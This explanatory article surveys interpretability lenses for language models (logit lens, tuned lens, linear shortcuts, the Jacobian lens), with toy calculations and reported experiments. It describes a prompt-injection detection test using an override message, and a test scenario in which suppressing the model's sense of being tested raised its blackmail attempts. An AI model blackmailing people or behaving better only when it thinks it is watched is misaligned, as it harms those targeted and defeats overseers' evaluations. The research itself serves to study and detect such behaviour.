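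They then wrote four prompts whose next tokens have output embeddings aligned with the early head's output. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Attribution gave the head a high score for favoring "bottom" over "top". But the score hardly changed when they fed the head unrelated text, while the scores of other high-scoring heads changed a great deal. The head's effect on the choice of "bottom" therefore did not depend on the prompt.

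A full list of contributions would still be correct here, because it includes the negative contributions from the erasing heads. The mistake is interpreting one entry without the others. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results by replacing activations during a run. Their evidence comes from one head in one small model, and they designed the prompts to mislead.

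Opposing contributions are common in other models, although they need not all be erasure. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split predictions in 18 models into contributions from single neurons and single coordinates of attention heads. The contributions against the predicted token were typically seven times as large as the net total. A prediction seemed to depend on thousands of components, or even 200,000, when contributions were measured against the sum of their absolute values, but dozens were enough when they were measured against the net total. The choice of total matters even in the toy model, where the feed-forward sublayer's contribution of 4 to "sat" is 57% of the absolute total of 7, but 133% of the net logit of 3.

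Oskin's intervention is better evidence than such percentages, which depend heavily on the denominator. In a model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2, keeping about eight components at the last position and setting the rest there to zero still produced the same token. Keeping eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. Components at earlier positions kept running, so these eight are only part of the computation.

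### Removing components and what the rest of the model does

Removing components can also give misleading results. In *Characterize Then Distill*, Saha Roy (2026) replaced each head's output with its average to study how Qwen3-14B assigns diagnosis codes to hospital records. At positions where the model had no code to choose, 591 of its 1,600 heads still appeared to have a significant effect on a randomly chosen letter. Saha Roy therefore subtracted this background effect before ranking the heads.

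Other components can also respond to the removal. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured these responses on sentences like the one about Mary and John. They set to zero the heads that copy the correct name, and compared the direct contribution lost with the actual fall in the logit difference between the two names. The gap between these amounts has three sources:

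- Copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of a name the model is about to predict, have less to suppress.
- The remaining heads and feed-forward sublayers change their contributions.
- The final normalisation changes.

In GPT-2 XL, removing ten heads set off responses worth 0.97 logits, of which reduced suppression supplied 0.32 and the other components 0.51.

The size of the response depended strongly on the model. When Gupta and colleagues removed heads with a combined direct contribution of 0.5 logits from Pythia-410M, the correct name's lead rose by about 0.05. Removing the same amount from Pythia-12B lowered the lead by 0.38. The difference is partly because the copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one.

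On this task, direct attribution predicted the effect of removal fairly well in the largest model and failed in the smallest. The attribution was still correct for the unmodified model, where the heads did add 0.5 logits to the lead. Someone who only removed the heads from Pythia-410M, without measuring their direct contribution, would have concluded that they played no part in the prediction.

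## Trained corrections for each layer

The logit lens and direct logit attribution both apply W_U to vectors from layers that it was not trained to read. This often worked on GPT-2, but in 2021 nostalgebraist found that the logit lens extracted little of use from the GPT-Neo models. A modified version passes the early state through the model's last layer before decoding it,

softmax(W_U Norm(h_l + F_L(h_l)))

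where F_L(h_l) is what the last layer would add to h_l. This helped only partly. Belrose and colleagues show an example from GPT-Neo-2.7B, in which the readings make no sense before layer 21. The lens also gave implausible predictions on BLOOM and OPT-125M.

Belrose and colleagues also measured a bias that a user could miss more easily than nonsense output. They averaged each token's probability over all positions in a large sample of text, for both the final output (p̄) and the lens at layer l (q̄_l), then computed KL(p̄ ‖ q̄_l). The divergence was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. At 4 bits, the lens's average probability for a token drawn from p̄ is typically 16 times too low. By comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits on this measure.

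A lens can have low bias without being informative. For example, a lens that output p̄ at every position, regardless of the text, would have no bias.

### Why early states do not fit the output matrix

The logit lens leaves out any constant vector that later layers add to every state. If the toy layer's (0, 2) is such a constant, adding it to h_0 before decoding reproduces the model's output exactly.

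A few coordinates with very large values can also distort a reading, because normalisation divides by the size of the whole vector. Suppose the toy model has a third coordinate, which W_U ignores, and the state at a middle layer is (1, 2, 100). RMSNorm divides it by about 58, so the logits shrink to nearly zero and the probabilities are 34% for "sat", 34% for "mat" and 32% for "cat". If a later layer removes the large value, the final output gives "sat" 66%.

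Even without extreme values, a direction can mean different things at different layers. Earlier, rotating h_1 = (1, 2) by 90° to (−2, 1) without rotating W_U changed the toy model's prediction from "sat" to "cat". Suppose that the model, again with two coordinates and no normalisation, stores this rotated state, and that an additional layer adds (3, 1) to turn it back. The logit lens then gives "cat" 71% at the rotated state. Multiplying that state by the matrix

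A = [[0, 1], [−1, 0]]

which turns any (x, y) into (y, −x), gives (1, 2) again, and "sat" returns to 72%.

To look for such drift in a real model, Belrose and colleagues compared the covariance matrices of hidden states at different layers of Pythia 12B. A covariance matrix records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. Two outlier coordinates that appear at layer 4 dominated the comparison. With those coordinates removed, the matrices became steadily less similar the further apart their layers were. The covariance often changed sharply at the final layer, the only one that W_U is trained to decode.

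However, covariance is only an indirect sign of drift. Rotating every state by 180° would reverse the sign of every logit in the toy model but leave the covariance unchanged.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens applies its trained affine map before the normalisation:

t_l = softmax(W_U Norm(A_l h_l + b_l))

The matrix A_l and the vector b_l form the translator for layer l. The model's own weights, including W_U, stay fixed. The vector b_l can add the average of the missing updates, while A_l can convert between bases and shrink outlier coordinates before they affect the normalisation.

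Belrose and colleagues trained each translator to minimise the average KL(p_L ‖ t_l) over many positions, where p_L is the model's final output. Each translator started with A_l as the identity matrix and b_l as zero, so the tuned lens began as the logit lens. Training ran for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 66 million tokens. They used validation data from the model's own pretraining where possible, and evaluated the lenses on separate text. Training a full set of translators took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 GPUs.

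A translator is much smaller than a new output matrix W_U. For the largest GPT-2, it has about 2.6 million parameters per layer, compared with 80 million for a new W_U. Belrose and colleagues found that training a new W_U for each layer took longer than training translators and often gave worse predictions.

On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens had consistently lower perplexity than the logit lens, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B it had much less bias. Some of this improvement is expected, since the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final output. But the comparison does show that an affine map can recover a good deal of predictive information that W_U alone does not.

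Another experiment helps explain why direct readings can be poor even when every layer improves the prediction. On Pythia 6.9B, Belrose and colleagues repeated a gradient test that Jastrzębski and colleagues had run on image classifiers. At every layer, the cosine between the layer's update and the gradient of the loss was negative at least 95% of the time, so the updates tend to improve a direct reading. But the cosines never exceeded 0.05 in magnitude. At most 0.25% of an update's squared length therefore lies along the gradient, so much of the update could consist of changes that do not affect the output of W_U.

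### What a translator can learn

Any trained probe may learn to solve the task itself. Suppose a model wrongly continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". A probe trained on correct answers could learn to extract "Canberra" from the hidden states, even if the model never uses that information. Training doesn't reward a translator for doing this, because the translator's target is the model's own output, "Sydney".

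This limits the risk but does not remove it. Training rewards a translator for any affine map that predicts the final output, even one that does work the later layers have yet to do. In the rotated toy example, the matrix A does exactly what the additional layer does, so we can describe it equally well as restoring the basis or as carrying out the layer's computation. An early "sat" in the tuned lens therefore shows that the output can be predicted from the state, but not that the model has already computed it. This is also why critics say that the tuned lens skips intermediate steps.

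An affine map can imitate only some functions, though. Suppose a later neuron has an activation of 1 for the state (−1, 0) and 0 for both (0, 0) and (1, 0). The least-squares straight-line fit gives 5/6, 1/3 and −1/6, respectively, so it predicts nonzero activations for the two states where the neuron is inactive.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes how this affects attribution. If an attention head in layer l adds the vector c to the stream, one can replace its direct contribution to token t, u_t · c, with u_t · A_l c. The corrected score accounts for drift between layers, but it still misses a head whose output points towards the answer only after a later feed-forward sublayer transforms it.

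### Testing the lens against the model

A translator could also rely on a feature that correlates with the output but that later layers ignore. Belrose and colleagues tested for this by changing hidden states. For a direction v of length 1, they replaced a state h with

h′ = h + (m − v · h) v

where m is the average of v · h over the dataset. This removes what is specific to the text along v. Setting the component to zero could be misleading, because a component that is always large may act as a constant, and removing it would do damage even though it carries no information about the text.

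The influence of v on the lens is the average KL divergence between the lens's outputs for h and h′. Causal basis extraction finds the direction with the greatest influence, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on. Belrose and colleagues then replaced the hidden state h with h′ in the model itself and measured the effect on the final output.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. No direction had a strong influence on the lens and a weak one on the model, as some would have if the translator relied on features the model ignores. Even the directions with the least influence on the lens changed the model's output by at least 0.002 bits, so the model is somewhat more sensitive than the lens.

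Belrose and colleagues also compared how the lens's and the model's outputs changed, because two outputs can change by the same amount in opposite ways. They replaced a state's components along the lens's ten most influential directions with those from another text. They measured how each token's log-probability changed in the lens and in the model, and computed the cosine between the two sets of changes, giving less weight to improbable tokens. If the lens raises "sat" by 1 and lowers "mat" by 1, while the model changes them by 2 and −2, the cosine is 1, because it ignores the overall size of the changes.

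In Pythia 160M, this stimulus-response alignment generally rose with depth and was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. Each lens had its own ten directions, so the comparison is not entirely like for like. Both this result and the 0.89 correlation come from small models.

Translators also work on layers and models they were not trained on. In Pythia 12B, using one layer's translator on a nearby layer raised the loss only modestly. The increase was larger when the two layers' covariance matrices were less similar (rank correlation −0.78), which supports drift as an explanation for the logit lens's failures. Translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On general text, their KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of translators trained on Vicuna. On a dataset of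 conversations, there was no significant difference.

### Detecting unusual prompts

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens could detect prompt injection, in which text inserted into a prompt overrides the user's instructions. They gave Pythia 12B nine question-answering and classification tasks, with and without an added message telling it to ignore other instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log-probability of every possible answer at every layer. They then fitted two standard outlier detectors to data from normal prompts only and tested whether the detectors could identify the altered prompts.

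The baseline measured, without a lens, how far the hidden state at the middle layer lay from the states seen on normal prompts. The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, and each lens's score is from the better of the two detectors.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| MC TACO | 0.74 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
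| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Five other tasks | 1.00 | 0.78–1.00 | 1.00 |

The tuned lens and the baseline were both perfect or nearly perfect on five tasks, and the baseline did clearly better on MC TACO and SciQ. The tuned lens beat the baseline only on ARC-Challenge, where the logit lens did almost as well. Since the added message had nearly the same wording each time, a detector might have responded to that wording rather than to any conflict between instructions. The experiment shows that the series of readings contains a usable signal, but it gives little reason to use the readings instead of a simpler detector.

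The tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens was clearer in a test of question difficulty. For each question, Belrose and colleagues compared the layer where the top answer stopped changing with the point in training where the model's answer stopped changing. Questions that the model learned later in training should also need more layers. The tuned lens gave the stronger correlation on 8 of 11 tasks. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

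### Linear shortcuts between layers

At about the same time, Yom Din, Karidi and colleagues (2023), in *Jump to Conclusions*, developed a similar correction with a different target. They fitted a matrix M that predicts a later hidden state from an earlier one. With squared error as the measure, M minimises the average of

|M h_l − h_m|²

over many positions, where m is the later layer. If m is the last layer, W_U can decode the predicted state. These readings were more accurate than direct ones in several kinds of model, and Yom Din and colleagues report that GPT-2 and BERT often predict their final output in early layers. As with the tuned lens, "predict" here means that a fitted map can recover the output from the state.

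Squared error penalises errors in every coordinate equally, whether or not they affect the token scores. If the toy model's third coordinate took large, varying values at both layers, M would have to predict those values accurately, even though W_U gives them zero weight. The tuned lens's KL loss would penalise errors in that coordinate only through their effect on normalisation. An advantage of squared error is that M has to reproduce the whole state, including information used for purposes other than predicting the next token. Squared error can also train maps between any two layers, whereas a translator always maps to the output.

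*Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) shrinks these shortcuts by splitting M into two narrow matrices that pass the state through only 1% of the model's width. For a width of 1,600, the two matrices together have 51,200 entries instead of 2.56 million, but they reduce the state to 16 numbers and so can carry over only 16 of its original directions.

### Results on newer models

Belrose and colleagues tested models released from 2019 to 2023. Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 cover the newer Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, which are still much smaller than the largest current systems.

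*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) applied the logit lens to four Qwen 2.5 models and Llama 3.1 8B on 500 yes-or-no questions. The median KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the final output fell below 0.1 nats (0.14 bits) only in the last one to three layers. A large divergence may reflect later layers changing the prediction rather than an error in the lens. In an exploratory check on 100 questions with a single random seed, switching to tuned lenses did not appear to significantly affect the paper's main results, which concern how far different models agree.

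Better agreement with the final output does not always make a lens more useful. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a model's answer was correct from features of the lens readings, such as their entropy and the rank of the chosen token. For three Llama models on TriviaQA questions, the area under the ROC curve was 0.79 to 0.85 with the logit lens and 0.78 to 0.85 with the tuned lens. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, the logit lens scored 0.01 to 0.03 higher. Liu and colleagues suggest that the translators add no predictive information. But their classifiers received features from every layer and could learn to correct for systematic errors in the logit lens, so the test does not show which lens gives the better reading at a given layer.

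The two lenses can also give opposite results for the early layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that at the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the tuned lens's top predictions were among the ten most frequent tokens, compared with about 33% of the final predictions. With the logit lens, rare tokens dominated the early layers. It is therefore unclear whether the frequent tokens come from the model or from the translator's training.

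Gupta and colleagues argue that the frequent-token predictions come from the model. They found that each token's average probability under the tuned lens matches its average in the final output, so the lens does not give frequent tokens too much probability overall. This is weak evidence, because the training loss rewards this match. If a translator could extract nothing from the state, it would minimize the loss by giving the average distribution p̄ everywhere, and its top prediction would always be a very frequent token.

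In a second, stronger check, they retrained the lens after cutting the contribution of "the" to the loss by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This suggests that the early states do favour "the", although training on other frequent tokens with similar output embeddings might also raise its score.

They also compared the lens with an intervention. During a multiple-choice question, they replaced the hidden state at the answer position with one from a task that asks whether a text is positive or negative. The model still answered with A, B, C or D when they did this at an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. In GPT-2 XL, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 2 7B, the first layer at which the valid options filled the tuned lens's top ranks predicted where this switch would occur. The prediction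 failed for Llama 3 8B, where tokens that were not valid options, such as "neutral", stayed near the top.

Krojer and colleagues trained translators on image patches for four combinations of language model and vision encoder. The share of interpretable patches rose by 1.8 percentage points from 7.1% in one combination and fell in the other three. A lack of data may have contributed to these weak results, since the translators were trained on only about 1.15 million patches, compared with the 66 million tokens used to train the original lenses.

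The uncorrected reading is more relevant for some purposes, such as choosing the layer at which to add a steering vector, a vector meant to push the output towards a chosen answer. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) uses both lenses to make this choice. Its tuned lenses, trained on 100 million tokens, greatly improved the readings at some middle layers of Gemma-2-2B. Yet the logit lens found the best layer for steering, or one nearly as good, in four of five families of tasks, while the tuned lens did so in only one. On analogies, steering at the layer chosen with the tuned lens gave 8% of the best achievable effect. The study's explanation is that the logit lens measures what steering uses. The steering vector is added to the model's own stream, and the later layers take it as input without a translator correcting it first.

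## Reading a hidden state by its average effect on later output

Steering works because later layers carry the effect of an added vector through to the output. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, interprets hidden states by estimating this kind of effect. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced the method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on the company's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens calculates how small changes to a hidden state change the model's final states and averages the results over many texts, whereas the tuned lens trains a map to predict the output.

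### What a Jacobian measures

The layers after layer l compute a function from a hidden state of d numbers to a final state of d numbers. The Jacobian J of this function is a d by d matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th output number changes with the j-th input number. Adding a small vector δ to the hidden state changes the final state by approximately Jδ.

With the attention head and neuron assumed earlier, the toy layer turns the state (x, y) of a one-token text into (|x|, y + 2 max(0, x)). For "cat", which starts at (1, 0), raising x by 0.1 changes the final state from (1, 2) to (1.1, 2.2). For "mat", which starts at (−1, −1), the neuron is inactive, and the same change only lowers the first final coordinate by 0.1. The two Jacobians are

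J_cat = [[1, 0], [2, 1]] and J_mat = [[−1, 0], [0, 1]]

In longer texts, a state also affects later positions through attention. In "cat sat", the head at "sat" attends mostly to "cat", so a change to the state at "cat" changes the final states at both positions. Each pair of a source position t and a target position t′ ≥ t therefore has its own Jacobian.

### Averaging over positions and texts

The J-lens uses the average of all these matrices,

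J_l = E[∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(l,t)]

where E denotes the average over source positions, target positions and texts. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled to resemble pretraining data. The reading is then

softmax(W_U Norm(J_l h_l))

Setting J_l to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

A Jacobian from a single text would mix a direction's general effect on the output with effects specific to that text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a direction for "spider" may raise the logit of "8". It won't do so in most other texts, so averaging over many texts leaves mainly the effects that recur. The average also includes later positions, so it covers words the model may only output further on. In a text of 128 tokens, only 128 of the 8,256 pairs have the same source and target position.

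Suppose that a corpus for the toy model consists of one-token texts, three quarters of them "cat" and one quarter "mat". The average Jacobian is

J = [[0.5, 0], [1.5, 1]]

Multiplying h_0 = (1, 0) by the average matrix gives (0.5, 1.5). Without normalisation, W_U turns this into 59% for "sat", 36% for "mat" and 5% for "cat". J_cat alone reproduces the model's actual output of 72%, 27% and 1%. The average is less accurate for this text, but the same matrix applies to every text.

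The calculation takes one backward pass per text for each of the d output coordinates and needs no training target. Gurnee and colleagues got fairly similar results when they held the attention weights fixed, used only the same position or only later ones, or took medians instead of means. For Sonnet 4.5, they measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readings noisier.

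All these versions still use one approximation. A Jacobian describes the effect of a small change, but the lens multiplies the whole hidden state by it.

### J-lens vectors and the J-space

Before normalisation, a token's score under the J-lens is u_t · J_l h, which equals (J_lᵀ u_t) · h. Each token therefore has its own direction at each layer, v_t = J_lᵀ u_t, which is a row of W_U J_l. Gurnee and colleagues call these directions J-lens vectors. In the toy model they are (−0.5, 0) for "cat", (2, 1) for "sat" and (1.5, 1) for "mat".

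A model has many more tokens than dimensions, so combinations of J-lens vectors can produce practically any state. The J-space contains only the weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors with no negative weights, where k is usually no more than 25. With k = 1, the toy model's J-space consists of three rays from the origin. The closest point in it to h_0 = (1, 0) is (0.8, 0.4), on the ray for "sat". This point is the J-space component of h_0. It has 80% of the squared length of h_0, and the remainder is (0.2, −0.4). A real model has too many combinations to try them all, so a greedy search finds an approximation to the closest point.

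In Sonnet 4.5, about 25 J-lens vectors were active in a typical middle-layer state, meaning each improved the approximation more than a random vector would. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random vectors explained. Most of the variation in a hidden state therefore lies outside the J-space.

Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space with the global workspace, which a neuroscientific theory uses to explain how information becomes consciously accessible. They take no position on subjective experience, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* concludes that the results neither demonstrate it in Claude nor rule it out. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces invited responses from outside experts. One response, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, is by Dehaene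 and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the theory and whose questions led to changes in the study before publication.

### Swapping an item the model has chosen

In one experiment, a prompt told Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it in one word. Just before the answer, the J-lens gave "Soccer", which the model then named. To test whether this reading reflected something the model used, Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for another sport. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors of the old and new items. The coordinates c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse, are the amounts of the two vectors that best reproduce the state. The swap is

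h′ = h + V(c′ − c)

where c′ is c with its two entries exchanged. Everything at right angles to both vectors stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "Rugby".

They repeated this in fourteen categories, choosing new items that were not among the model's ten most probable outputs. The new item entered the top five in 88% of trials. Some success was likely, because the J-lens is defined to select directions by their effect on output words.

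A second version of the test used concept vectors obtained without the J-lens. Each vector was the state before the model's answer to "Tell me about" that concept, minus the average for 100 other concepts. Each was then split into its J-space component, with k = 16, and the rest. The J-space component held only 6–7% of the variance. With changes of the same size, swapping the J-space components put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. The 5% fell to zero when the relevant J-lens coordinates were also held at their original values throughout the run.

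Having a word in the J-space does not force the model to say it. When the J-lens vector for "lightning" was added to the states of a user's message, the model said "lightning" only at the point in its answer where it had to name a thought that someone might have planted.

### Unspoken intermediate steps

A harder test involves words that the model uses to reach an answer but never outputs. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens gave "spider" at middle layers. Swapping the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, swapping the intermediate step for a random alternative changed the top answer as intended in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

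Swapping the intermediate steps took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answers directly. This suggests that the intermediate swaps don't work simply because the vector for "spider" already contains part of the direction for "8". If they did, both kinds of swap should take effect at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the test again with different vectors. To get each one, they averaged the states from prompts that implied the same intermediate step and subtracted the average over all steps. They then split the vectors with k = 25, and the J-space components held roughly 10–15% of the variance. The table compares the results on 90 prompts with those of the earlier experiment.

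| Component swapped | Chosen item enters top five | Intended answer comes first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with J-space coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The second test is stronger evidence than the first, because the researchers swapped a word other than the model's answer. However, it separates the J-space component from the remainder less clearly, since changing the remainder redirected the answer nearly half as often as changing the J-space component. Most of the remainder's effect depended on later changes in the J-space.

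Silent arithmetic gave the clearest sequence of steps. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 correctly answers 49. With layers numbered from 0 to 100 by percentage of depth, 21 ranked first in the J-lens around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only near the end. To check the timing, Gurnee and colleagues replaced one of these values at a time by adding the difference between the average states for two values. Replacing 21 changed the answer only around layer 71, replacing 42 did so around layer 79, and replacing 49 did so only in the last few layers.

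Swapping vectors in Sonnet 4.5 showed that later steps use these values. Replacing 42 with 63 greatly raised the probability of 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. But swapping the vectors for 17 or 4 had almost no effect, so the first addition seems to happen outside the J-space.

### Readable words the model does not use

A word can appear in the J-lens without affecting the model's current task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages in different languages and replaced the J-lens vector for each passage's language with the vector for another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model said the passage was in French and, when asked for a famous author who wrote in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the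 J-lens about equally often in all these tasks, so the reading alone could not show which tasks the word affected.

A model's output can also depend on information that doesn't appear in the readings. When the model continued a passage with a fixed line width, it broke lines in roughly the right place, although no number appeared in the readings. Numbers did appear when the model was asked for the length of a line.

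In a wider test of 192 trials, the researchers swapped an item such as "France" for another in prompts that asked for different facts about it. The intended answer ranked first in 76 trials, and in 101 when the swap was twice as strong. At normal strength, the swap worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. The failures mostly involved items whose J-lens vectors were weak in the original state. The model may represent small numbers along directions that do not match their tokens, or may process them outside the J-space.

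Removing the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each position had similarly uneven effects. Gurnee and colleagues kept the vectors for tokens that the model was likely to output next. Removal across the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly changed sentiment classification or multiple-choice scores on MMLU. It hurt performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly.

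The readings were also useful outside such constructed tasks. In a test scenario that gave Sonnet 4.5 an opportunity for blackmail, the J-lens gave "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the vectors for these and related words, the share of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The researchers compared these runs only with unmodified ones, so the role of these specific words is less certain than in the swap experiments.

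### Which layers give coherent readings

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92, the scores strongly favoured a few tokens, and the top token often stayed the same across neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the readings switched to the next token.

The early noise may arise because the early states do not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or because the average Jacobian fails to pick it up. In an experiment that did not use the lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, (1 − α)e_B + αe_A, in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". They used sixteen pairs of countries and forty sentences. In early layers, the state moved smoothly from one country to the other as α increased. From about layer 38, it stayed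 near one country, then switched sharply to the other.

This shows that the model's processing changes at about the depth where the readings become coherent. The earlier states may still contain something the model could verbalise, and Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open. Even in the middle layers, they could not make sense of some of the top tokens.

### Three lenses on the same intermediate steps

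To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues collected six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate word that did not appear in the text and was not the predicted output. They counted how often each lens ranked that word among its top k tokens at any layer, for a range of k values.

The J-lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step questions and word associations but substantial on translation, arithmetic, rhymes and misspelled words. The tuned lens came last overall. It found almost none of the intermediate words on associations and rhymes, but those readings came from a full stop and a line break, where the next token carries little information about the task.

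For one prompt whose answer is "red", the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it gave only fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. Gurnee and colleagues describe this as skipping ahead and call the tuned lens "too good at its job".

The remark is fair because Belrose and colleagues trained the tuned lens to match the model's final output, so giving "red" early is a success. In this comparison, a lens that predicted the output perfectly at every layer would never rank the intermediate word first. The result shows that the tuned lens is a poor tool for finding intermediate steps, but it does well at the task it was trained for. It agreed with the final output better than the other two lenses at every layer, while the J-lens did worse than even the logit lens through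 most of the network.

The J-lens is at a disadvantage on that measure because it uses derivatives, and the derivative of a constant is zero. It therefore leaves out any constant vector that later layers add to every state. The logit lens also leaves out this vector, but the tuned lens can learn it as its bias.

The bias can also dominate the reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed it, the tuned lens gave nearly the same readings as the logit lens in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. The tuned lens's better predictions there came from the bias, which is the same vector for every text. This makes it more plausible that the frequent words in tuned-lens readings of Pythia 6.9B's early layers came from the translator rather than the model, although the two studies used different models.

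The J-lens also did better in experiments that changed the hidden states. On two-step questions, removing its vector for the intermediate word changed the output about twice as much, measured by KL divergence, as removing either other lens's vector for that word. Swaps along J-lens vectors also changed the answer more often in all three sizes of Claude. The J-lens did better than both alternatives even with averages from as few as ten texts. Gurnee and colleagues still found the simpler logit lens very useful in practice, because it showed much of the same content in later layers.

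### Applying the J-lens to weights

J-lens vectors can also replace the rows of W_U when one interprets a weight in terms of tokens. This partly accounts for the layers between the weight and the output. Gurnee and colleagues applied J-lens vectors to transcoders, which are trained to approximate feed-forward sublayers and have separate input and output vectors for each feature.

One feature's input vector scored highly for "water" in several languages and for common French words such as "avec". Its output vector favoured "eau", the French for "water", and fragments beginning with "ea". Together, these results suggest that the feature helps translate the concept of water into French.

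One feature activated most strongly on texts that looked like ordinary technical prose, but its J-lens tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the researchers suppressed this feature in the blackmail scenario, the number of runs in which the model said it was in a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. The researchers selected these examples, and most features in the dictionaries they examined did not align closely with a small set of J-lens vectors.

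### When an average slope is also a best fit

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, examined what the average Jacobian means mathematically. Let y be the average of the final states at the current and later positions. The linear map that best predicts y from a hidden state h, as measured by squared error, has the slope

W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

where Cov denotes covariance. If h has a Gaussian distribution and y is a smooth function of h alone, a result known as Stein's lemma gives

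E[J] = W*

The average Jacobian then equals the matrix that a regression would give. Yom Din and colleagues fitted a similar regression for their linear shortcuts, but theirs predicted only a single later state.

The toy model shows why the distribution matters. In the corpus above, the first coordinate is 1 in three quarters of cases and −1 in the rest. The layer adds 2 to the second coordinate when the first is 1, and 0 when it is −1. The average slope is 0.75 × 2 = 1.5, but the straight line through the two outcomes has a slope of 1. If the first coordinate had a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, both slopes would be 1.

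Under these conditions, a correlational lens fitted by squared error would match a causal one. Real hidden states do not meet them. Gurnee and colleagues, who use the same lemma to justify one of their extensions, point out that the states are not Gaussian and that the output depends on more than one state. A regression can pick up correlations with other positions, whereas a Jacobian measures only the effect of the state itself. The tuned lens may also differ from the J-lens partly because it has a different target, the next token.

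On Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues found that the errors from nonlinearity and from non-Gaussian states both shrank towards the output. They suggest this explains the poor early readings. Their combined error is hard to interpret because it adds a squared error in the predicted states to a squared difference between two matrices, which are different kinds of quantity.

They also measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, especially in later layers. In many of these pairs, the two positions were the same or neighbouring. Others involved a few positions that influenced many later ones or were influenced by many earlier ones. The average therefore covers future text much less evenly than the number of pairs suggests, and it often reflects what the model will output soon.

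Yan and colleagues report that using only the 10–20% of positions with the largest Jacobians made the lens considerably better at finding intermediate concepts. They also tried to separate near-term predictions from more persistent concepts by keeping or removing the pairs with equal positions, but the lens got better or worse at finding both together. They describe the work as unfinished.

### Concepts longer than one token

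The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can show "blackmail" only as a fragment such as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tested two extensions. The template lens starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word w, Claude writes passages that should continue with w, and the researchers average the model's states just before the word would appear. If μ_w is this average, μ the average over all words and Σ the covariance matrix of the states, the word's vector is

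t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. The vector points in the direction that best separates contexts leading to w from the others.

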